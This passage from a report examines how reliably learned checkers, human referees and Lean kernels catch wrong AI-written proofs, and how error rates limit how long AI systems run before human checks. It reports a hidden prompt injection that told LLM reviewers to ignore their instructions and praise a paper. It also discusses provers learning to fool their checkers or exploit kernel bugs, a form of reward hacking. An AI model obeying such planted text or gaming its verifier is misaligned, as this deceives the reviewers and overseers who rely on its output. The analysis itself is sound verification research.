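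If the version with the graph still solved several more problems across repeated runs, that would be good evidence for organising lemmas in software. If the difference disappeared, LEAP's advantage over Numina's agent probably came from spending more or from a better interface to Lean. Adding Nexus's pool to the same loop would test whether sharing unfinished proofs among workers helps.

The researchers should choose the problems in advance, so that no system benefits from the choice. Using all 353 Erdős problems, at $150 each, would cost up to about $53,000 per version, and if each version solved only about nine, a difference of two or three could easily be luck. Problems that the plain loop solves about half the time would give more information per dollar. The researchers would still need a separate test on whole papers, because a graph that doesn't help with a 200-line proof might be essential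 for one with hundreds of lemmas.

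## How often do learned and human checks pass a wrong proof?

All the provers in the last section finished with a check in Lean. If a proof exists only in prose, a model or a person has to do the final check. The reliability of that check depends on the share of wrong proofs it accepts (*a*) and the share of right proofs it rejects (*r*). To measure either rate, researchers need proofs already known to be right or wrong, which are easy to find for old competition problems but scarce for research problems.

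### Tests on proofs with known verdicts

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify, their checker that examines one suspected error at a time, on three such collections. According to Liu, Putnam100 contains 50 right and 58 wrong solutions to Putnam competition problems. Hard2Verify contains 37 right and 163 wrong solutions, which models wrote and mathematicians marked step by step. FirstProof-Eval contains 35 right and 59 wrong proofs of research lemmas.

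The researchers set each checker's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of the correct proofs. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each one still accepted.

| Checker | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes on the whole proof | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b in OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b in OSVerify, after training | 10% | 17% | 38% |
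| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes on the whole proof | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini in OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

A single judgment of the whole proof was even worse. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, neither model's single judgments stayed within the 5% limit, so the only way to meet it was to accept every proof.

Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate the case where a problem is beyond the checker's ability. Current frontier models would probably do better on the same proofs. But other features of the test inflate the checkers' scores. The researchers picked each threshold using the same proofs they then scored. On Putnam100, the right solutions were official ones and the wrong ones came from models, so a trained checker could do well partly by telling official solutions from model-written ones. That may be why training cut false accepts from 30% to 10% on Putnam100 but only from 42%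 to 38% on the research lemmas.

The samples are also small. GPT-5 mini's 40% comes from only 59 wrong proofs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 53%. Even so, the rate is far too high for unsupervised research. If one proof in ten were right, about 79% of the proofs such a checker passed would be wrong.

The lowest false-accept rate in these tests came from combining *Pseudo-formalization* with OSVerify's validator. *Pseudo-formalization* divides a prose proof into self-contained blocks and checks each block separately. It passed 10% of the wrong proofs in Hard2Verify when gpt-oss-120b voted on the errors it raised, and 6% when OSVerify's validator examined those errors instead.

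### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

The makers of a benchmark decide how many of its proofs are right, but nobody controls that number when a system works on open problems, and most of its proofs may be wrong. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its agent with a separate verifier, on 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős problems website. Feng and colleagues report that experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of the solutions that Aletheia's verifier had passed.

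The experts found 137 of the 200 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and most of these questions already had an answer in the literature. Liu counts four open problems that Aletheia solved by itself.

The undetected error rate *u* was therefore 68.5%, or 93.5% if misreadings count as errors. The same system scored 95.1% on olympiad-style problems, so a good score on problems with known solutions is a poor guide to performance on open ones.

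These numbers don't show whether Aletheia's verifier was bad, because we don't know how many of the drafts it checked were right. From the formula for *u*, and ignoring false rejects, the verifier must have passed 137 wrong proofs for every 63 right ones. If one draft in ten was right, it accepted 24% of the wrong drafts. If only one in 1,000 was right, it accepted just 0.2% of them, which would make it a very good checker. To tell these cases apart, we would need a count of the rejected drafts and experts to read a sample of them.

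Lean would have caught the 137 wrong proofs but not necessarily the misreadings. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) re-examines the nine Erdős results that AlphaProof Nexus proved in Lean. These belong to seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. The answer to a fifth depends on what "density" means. The other two are still open because the system settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

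Neither kind of check detects that a result is already known. Liu recounts that GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 397 in January 2026, and that the problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own current work, to test models on research problems. They had already proved each lemma but had not published the proofs, so a model could not have memorised them.

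OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model. It acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether proofs of such problems are correct without expert review. Experts judged about five of its proofs correct. OpenAI initially believed that a sixth, for problem 2, was also correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

Aletheia returned solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems. A majority of the assessors accepted all six, though they disagreed about one. The verifier seems to have done much better here than on the Erdős problems, where it passed 137 wrong proofs. The most likely explanation is that every First Proof lemma had a short proof, so more of the drafts were right to begin with. Six successes are also weak evidence, because a system whose accepted proofs were wrong 39% of the time would still get all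 six right about one time in 20.

For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, which prevented anyone from publishing only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, which could mean anywhere from 7 to 28 passing submissions, depending on how many systems passed on each problem.

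These grades don't convert directly into error rates. The referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, so a correct proof could get a low grade, and they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. The most useful figure for estimating human error would be how often two referees disagreed about whether the same proof was correct.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release is the largest collection of AI proofs to come out at one time. Its 722 manuscripts cover 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model attempted. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

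Leech and colleagues put the share of this work with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The gap may come mostly from counting manuscripts rather than problems, since 162 is about 44% of the 372 problems. Buzzard found that some of the Lean code leaves out the paper's main theorem. The rest of the work depended on OpenAI's internal checks until outsiders could read it. Friedman objected on Proofs and Prompts that people were treating the problems as solved on the day of release.

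The first corrections came within a day of the release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs and correcting statements to fixing a single outdated citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal at the frontier of mathematics.

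Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and all the corrections together come to 2.4%. Both are minimums, because they include only errors that somebody noticed almost immediately. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more. The three withdrawals came from one mistake. Papers that share a lemma can fail together, so the number of withdrawn papers may jump suddenly.

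Among the 11 OpenAI preprints that OSVerify reviewed, the error rate was 100% if any real mistake counts and zero if only a false main result counts. A repairable mistake in a lemma matters to someone who cites that lemma, even if it doesn't matter to someone who needs only the main theorem.

Nie and colleagues picked papers that claimed important results, so the papers were not a random sample. With a random sample, even zero failures out of 11 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 24%.

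No one outside OpenAI can calculate *a* for its internal checks. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, readers can't tell how many wrong drafts the checks caught. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has set up protocols for revising the papers. These should eventually produce a better count of errors among the accepted proofs, but no information about the rejected ones.

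### What human referees miss

Human experts judged the proofs in all these studies, so the experts' own mistakes limit how much the figures can show. Mathematicians have accepted wrong proofs before. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. OSVerify has found mistakes in papers published in leading mathematical journals, and their authors have made revisions. Human readers and the 12 rounds of AI review had all missed the error in the Manin constant draft.

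These examples don't give a rate. A journal's corrections show some of the wrong papers it accepted, but its rejections are confidential, and many accepted papers get few careful readers afterwards.

When the medical journal BMJ sent reviewers papers with nine major errors planted in each, they found on average no more than about a third of the errors. A reviewer who misses two-thirds of errors would still reject most papers with nine serious ones, but would accept a proof with a single fatal error two-thirds of the time. Mathematical referees may do better because they can follow an argument line by line, whereas a medical reviewer usually can't repeat the trial.

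Some reviewers now pass the work to a language model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper, since retracted by its publisher, that contained a hidden instruction for language models to ignore their previous instructions and write a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The same sentence could be a comment in a Lean file, but it wouldn't affect the proof check because the kernel never processes comments.

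Retraction Watch also reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. About one in 277 of the papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Reviewers and editors let these papers through even though looking up a reference is much easier than checking a proof. The audit didn't measure how many such papers they stopped.

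### Training a prover against its checker

The hidden instruction was meant to fool a learned checker. Training a prover on a checker's marks, as DeepSeek did, can also lead to proofs that fool the checker, even if no one intends it.

In the earlier example, a checker passes 5% of wrong proofs and 90% of right ones, and the model is right once in ten tries, so a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. If developers then train the model to imitate its accepted proofs until the checker accepts everything it writes, in the simplest case the mixture stays the same, and a third of the new proofs are wrong too. The model has improved a great deal, since 90% of its proofs used to be wrong. But the checker misses all the remaining errors, so *a*, the share of wrong proofs that pass, has risen from 5% to 100%.

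Real training won't follow this model exactly. A language model might learn sound methods from its correct proofs and make fewer errors of every kind, or it might learn a style that makes wrong proofs look convincing, because that is easier to learn than mathematics. Either way, researchers can't safely apply a false-accept rate measured before training to the trained model.

Search creates the same pressure without any training. If a system generates thousands of lemmas and keeps those that pass, it keeps the false ones that the verifier wrongly accepts. Liu compares the buildup of false lemmas in a shared graph of facts to a denial-of-service attack.

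### Better checks and more of them

Supporters of prose checking reply that these rates are falling. The results from Nie and colleagues support this, because a better procedure improved checking with the same model. On average, OSVerify left people 46% fewer wrong proofs to read than voting on whole proofs did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. On the research lemmas, the trained version matched the untrained version's performance with about a quarter of the computation.

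Their other reply is that several checks are better than one. If three independent checkers each pass 40% of wrong proofs and reject 5% of right ones, only 6.4% of wrong proofs would get past all three. However, 14% of right proofs would be rejected by at least one checker.

But the checkers have to make different mistakes. If each of the 12 AI reviews of the Manin constant draft independently had a 30% chance of catching the error, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 70 cases. The reviews more likely shared a weakness, since OSVerify caught the error.

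Liu describes another case, an AI-assisted proof that two bases studied in representation theory are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, after which OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. Liu helped develop OSVerify, so his notes would be less likely to include a case where it missed an error that another reviewer caught. Still, adding a different checking procedure seems to help more than repeating the same one.

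### A test with planted errors

Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's mathematical successes but not its failures. Their benchmark fixes 68 open Erdős problems in advance and requires a Lean proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and four other models resolved none. A test of checkers for prose proofs also needs to fix its test set in advance and report failures as well as successes, and it needs a reliable way of knowing which proofs are wrong.

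Researchers could collect correct research proofs that experts compared step by step with a Lean version, then plant one fatal error in half of them. They should also include wrong proofs that models produced on their own, since planted errors may be easier to spot. The right and wrong proofs would need to have the same authors, so that style couldn't be used to tell them apart. Learned checkers and human referees would then judge the same proofs without knowing how many were wrong. A checker would have to reject about 300 wrong proofs in a row for researchers to conclude with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of them.

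The researchers should also report how many errors all the checkers missed, because that number limits what adding more checks can achieve. They could then train a prover against one checker while experts periodically re-measure that checker's *a* without seeing its verdicts. If *a* stayed low and the checkers rarely missed the same errors, prose checking might be good enough for long projects. If *a* rose steadily, a prover trained this way would still need Lean or a human referee, even if its checker scored well at the start.

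## How far can the proof assistant itself be trusted?

People rely on Lean when they can't trust a learned checker or a human referee, so a fault in Lean itself would be serious. For three days in July 2026, a fault in Lean's kernel let it accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Four months later, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that its author had released only as Lean code.

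### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before that release, Buzzard had explained on Xena what to ask about a Lean project before believing that its theorem is true, especially if an AI wrote the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
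4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only people can decide whether a statement is faithful, but software can do most of the work on the rest.

Compiling is routine for a short file but was difficult for Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company asked Buzzard to look at. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled there, so this outside check depended on hardware supplied by the company whose work he was checking.

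Code that compiles may still not prove the claimed theorem. Lean lets an author add *axioms*, statements that it accepts without proof, and a dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. A file can also redefine a term so that a familiar-looking statement means something else. A reader would notice either trick in 20 lines of code but would probably miss it in 13 million lines.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. The three are the Axiom of Choice, an axiom that makes equivalent propositions equal, and one that lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 13 and 1 when counting hours on a clock.

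### The kernel bugs of 2026

A kernel bug can let through more than one wrong theorem. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof, and every other proposition follows from it. If a bug makes the kernel accept a proof of `False`, the kernel will also accept a proof of any other proposition.

Lean's developers had found very few such bugs before 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models then became good at finding them. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, and such code could already cheat in cruder ways.

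Three days later, Ramana Kumar published the Collatz "disproof", which he had produced with AI assistance. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it.

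On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour later (de Moura, 2026), and the corrected release came out the same day (Lean, 2026). The kernel was missing a check when it handled one complicated kind of definition. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, made that check.

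Some people suggested restricting the features that let code bypass the front end. De Moura rightly rejected this because an attacker can also tamper with compiled files or memory, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself.

Over the following days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in the kernel. It found several, and the developers had fixed them all by 1 August. More bugs were found later that summer.

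Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that people have found them there. In Rocq, several came from the kernel's treatment of recursive functions.

Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. But a system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof would also be rewarded for exploiting a bug, so it may learn to do so, just as a prover trained on a learned checker's scores may learn to fool that checker.

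### Exporting a proof and comparing its statement

The usual protection is to recheck the proof where its author's code can't interfere. Lean's *Comparator* does this using the submitted project and a short *challenge file*, which someone other than the proof's author can write. The challenge file imports only trusted libraries such as Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof.

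1. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox.
2. A separate program exports the theorem, its proof term and everything they depend on to a data file. The file contains no programs, so opening it can't run any hostile code.
3. Comparator checks that the exported theorem is the one in the challenge, with the same definitions, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. One or more kernels check the exported proof.

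Comparator guards against added axioms and altered definitions, so a person has to understand only the challenge file, not read the proof. But it still needs a correct kernel. Kumar's bug also got past Comparator, because the faulty step was in the exported proof itself. According to Lean's release notes, so did some of the other bugs from that summer, unless users also ran an external checker.

### What a second kernel adds

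Suppose a kernel has a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof. The real figure is unknown but surely much lower for an honest proof. If kernels fail independently, two would both accept the false proof once in 10,000 cases, and six would all accept it once in a trillion.

Now suppose that a tenth of the risk comes from a fault that all the kernels share. If *f* is the chance of the shared fault, and *b* is the chance that a kernel without it fails for a reason of its own, then *k* kernels all accept the false proof with probability

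$$f+(1-f)\,b^k$$

With *f* = 0.1% and *b* = 0.9%, a single kernel still fails 1% of the time, but adding more kernels helps much less:

| Number of kernels | All accept, if faults are independent | All accept, if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

The second kernel reduces the risk about ninefold, and the next four together barely reduce it further. After that, the only way to lower the risk is to use a kernel that doesn't have the shared fault.

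Lean's kernels do share faults. Lean4Lean had the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" because that part of its design was copied from the official kernel. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated one, and his proof got past nanoda as well. The official kernel and nanoda also accepted a later false proof, though Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean would have rejected it.

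The multiplication is also valid only if nobody is looking for a proof that defeats every kernel. Someone who knows of one bug in each kernel may be able to write a single proof that exploits them all. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug shortly before Kumar published his file. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug by the time he published, so the current version would have caught the false proof.

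Paulson was harsher, writing on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, catches all the mistakes that Selsam's AI had found by then. This partly answers Paulson, because an independent checker would have stopped those attacks, but it isn't a case of a checker exposing a false theorem that people believed.

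Paulson also criticizes Lean's kernel for doing too much. It has built-in rules for recursive data types, such as lists and trees, and the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" was in the code for these rules. In the HOL family of proof assistants, users construct such types from a few simpler principles. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't produce a false theorem. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. This is good advice for a new project with modest needs, but mathematicians who switched would lose Mathlib. Lean's developers seem to accept part of the criticism, since they are now simplifying the kernel's logic.

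### Kernels with a correctness proof

Another approach is to prove that a checker can't accept a false theorem. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it worked. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up.

Its successor, con-leche, comes with one general proof about the checker itself. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and their objects as members of those sets. `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one.

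Verification has not made the con-leche kernel slow. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. It executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The guarantee still rests on some assumptions:

- The set theory used in the proof must be consistent. No proof can remove this kind of assumption entirely, but most mathematicians already make it or something close to it. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some very large infinite sets added.
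- The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. This is circular, but it would cause trouble only if that proof had itself got through because of a kernel bug.
- The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program must work correctly.

To guard against compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with its own compiler. He then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. To go unnoticed, a compiler fault would now have to affect both versions in the same way.

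Since October 2026, Lean has included four other kernels alongside the official one: nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command runs all five, plus a "paranoid" build of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. A successful run means that all six accepted the proof, but they are closer to three independent designs, because the paranoid kernel runs the same code as the official one, Lean4Lean follows that code closely, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche.

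### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis is proved. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof that he had found with Claude, and every check that finished has accepted it. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …

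Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, which contain about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the note traces the argument to Stepanov's method for a similar problem about curves. That method uses polynomials that are zero to a high order at certain points, an idea with no obvious counterpart for the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with finding a substitute. He chose not to publish his prose version, which is more than 250,000 pages long, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

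Nobody could referee such a proof in the usual way. Torres contrasts it with Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written proof of the same hypothesis. Ravi Vakil posted a draft of that proof on the same day, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems with it.

**The statement.** Alpöge's final theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Written slightly differently, it is:

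```lean
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if *s* is a complex number other than 1, the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition has *k* + 1 because *k* can be 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the value at 1 is arbitrary and the condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work behind this statement the year before, so nobody wrote the statement to suit Alpöge's proof.

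Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a running record of his machine checks. The table shows their status at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, as reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | no errors | finished at 16:43 |
| List the axioms | only the three standard ones | |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | identical | |
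| Official Lean kernel, file by file | accepted all | finished about 18:17 |
| Nanoda on the exported proof | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche on the exported proof | accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Con-leche's comparison with the challenge file | all five main theorems match | |
| Lean4Lean, file by file | accepted all | finished about 21:55 |
| Official and paranoid kernels on the exported proof | still running | |
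| Comparator | statements and axioms passed, kernels still running | |

Two entries took more than one try. Lean4Lean first stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one of the types it used. A newer version of con-leche supported that type.

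The exported proof is 62 gigabytes. The official kernel uses only one processor thread, so it was much slower on the export than nanoda or con-leche. But the kernel had already accepted every file separately, so the unfinished run was a second check by the same kernel, this time on data that the author's code couldn't alter.

Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran Sutherland's checks through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Readers don't have to rely on Claude's opinion of the proof, because Sutherland published the exported proof, logs and commands, and anyone who has a computer with enough memory can repeat the runs. Also, a human programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote Nanoda, which contains none of the official kernel's code.

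The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, declared "full confidence" in the proof and went through Buzzard's questions one by one. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and con-leche had each confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, and several kernels, including con-ron, had accepted the proof.

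At the time of this claim, nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the exported proof. Comparator's own kernel runs had not finished, and Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for them. Some of the code used tactics that skip the front end's checks, which had stopped ordinary Lean code from reaching the July bug, so the kernels were the only safeguard. But con-leche's correctness proof covers any proof it accepts, however strange, so another run of the official kernel would have added little. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was about zero.

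### Checks that finished later

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on his university's servers, including a full compile, the list of axioms, a file-by-file run of the official kernel and a run of nanoda. He reports that they all passed on 21 November (Rubinstein 2026, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors, is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean proof of this connection, and by the next morning a complete Comparator run had also accepted the combination. Comparator's kernel runs on Alpöge's main theorem were still going at that point.

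A shorter proof then made this much less important in practice. Volunteers had tried to trim the 17 million lines by deleting code the final theorem didn't use, but they could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite, made with Claude, whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The compact edition takes one to two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled.

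The rewrite proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with all six kernels, and after five hours all of them had accepted it. He ran it without Comparator's sandbox, which his servers don't allow, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result. So even if someone found a fault in the original 17 million lines, the Riemann hypothesis would still have a proof that passed every available check, and many mathematicians could check it on a computer they already own.

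### Proofs too big to recheck

Few AI proofs get this much attention. Dozens of volunteers set aside other work for the Riemann hypothesis, but they are unlikely to do the same for the next thousand theorems. De Moura proposes making the full set of kernels easy enough to run that authors will run them all themselves.

Size may become the harder problem. The Lean proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem is already more than 50 million lines long, and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. At the Riemann proof's ratio of export size to code, a billion lines would produce an export file of about 3.5 terabytes. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't work at that scale. He wants a more compact export format and external checkers that can recheck just the parts that have changed.

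## Using failure rates to set how much a system may do alone

Lean's kernels can accept millions of lines that nobody reads, because an extra million lines adds almost no risk. With a weaker checker, someone has to decide how much a system may do before a person reviews its work. This amount is the system's *autonomy level*, and error rates limit it.

### From an error rate to a limit

Suppose a person will accept a chance *d* that a run contains an unnoticed error when the next human check comes. If each accepted step is wrong with probability *u*, the undetected error rate, then *n* steps are all right with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Keeping that above 1 − *d* requires

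$$n\le\frac{\ln(1-d)}{\ln(1-u)}\approx\frac{d}{u}$$

The table uses *d* = 5%, a proposer that gets 30% of its steps wrong, and a checker that rejects 10% of right steps. (With no check, the system rejects nothing.)

| Wrong steps that the checker passes (*a*) | Accepted steps that are wrong (*u*) | Steps allowed between human checks |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (no check) | 30% | 0 |
| 5% | 2.3% | 2 |
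| 1% | 0.47% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.048% | 107 |
| One in a million | 1 in 2.1 million | about 108,000 |

When *a* is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the limit by ten. With the checker that passes 5% of wrong steps, lowering the proposer's error rate from 30% to 1% also raises the limit, from 2 steps to 91. False rejects matter much less, since a checker that rejected half of all right steps would cut the limit by less than half.

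If the checker is sound, there is no need to limit how many proof steps a system may write alone, but people still have to check the formal statement and any definitions the system writes.

The rule also assumes that human checks catch errors. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had eight people supervise AI agents on everyday computer tasks, and in 5 of 40 trials the participants missed an error. If people miss a fixed share of errors, checking twice as often leaves about as many errors in the finished work, though less work is built on each mistake before someone finds it. More frequent checks leave fewer errors only if people catch a larger share of them when checking shorter stretches of work.

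### The price of a mistake and the price of a check

The 5% limit was arbitrary. A better limit comes from comparing the time a check takes with the time a missed error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers checked AI drafts. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, and a missed error wasted 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Skipping the check would therefore lose, on average, 600 minutes times the chance of an error, so a full check was worthwhile if that chance was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

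The same break-even point can serve as *d*. With the checker that passes 0.1% of wrong steps and a 27-minute human check, the limits are:

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Break-even *d* | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 4.5% | 96 |
| 100 hours | 0.45% | 9 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.045% | 0 |

Longer reviews, by contrast, raise the number of steps a system may take alone. If the human check took 4.5 hours instead of 27 minutes, the limit for a 100-hour mistake would return to 96 steps. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that in research mathematics, only a handful of people may be able to judge a result, and peer review typically takes over a year. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more. A shortage of reviewers can justify longer runs, but it doesn't make them safer.

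In *Counting the Bandages*, spot checks in which reviewers looked up just one line caught a third of the planted errors for a ninth of the price of a full check. Yet almost all the reviewers who knew the true error rate checked either everything or nothing.

If people can undo a mistake, it costs only the time to find it and redo the work. Suppose a check takes *H* minutes and redoing a step takes *w* minutes. A run of *n* steps contains an error with probability of about *nu*, and someone then has to redo about half the run on average. The combined cost per step is roughly

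$$\frac{H}{n}+\frac{nuw}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{2H}{uw}}$$

With the same checker, if each human check takes half an hour and each step takes a minute, the best interval between human checks is about 355 steps. About 16% of runs would then contain an error, over three times the original limit, but each of those runs would need only about three hours of rework. If the human check took four times as long, the best interval would double.

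Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model of this kind. It gives each step its own success rate and has separate times for noticing an error, finding the faulty step and redoing the work. A program then works backwards from the last step to choose when the user should check. The team tested the schedule on 48 people supervising simulated agents that made errors copied from real ones. The participants finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the schedule. The model applies only to tasks where a step is clearly right or wrong.

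If a mistake can't be undone, the check has to come before the harmful action, so its timing matters more than the number of steps between checks. A failed proof attempt wastes some computing time, but other people may use a false theorem before its author withdraws it.

### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed many scales for how independently an AI system works. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known modern example is the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering society.

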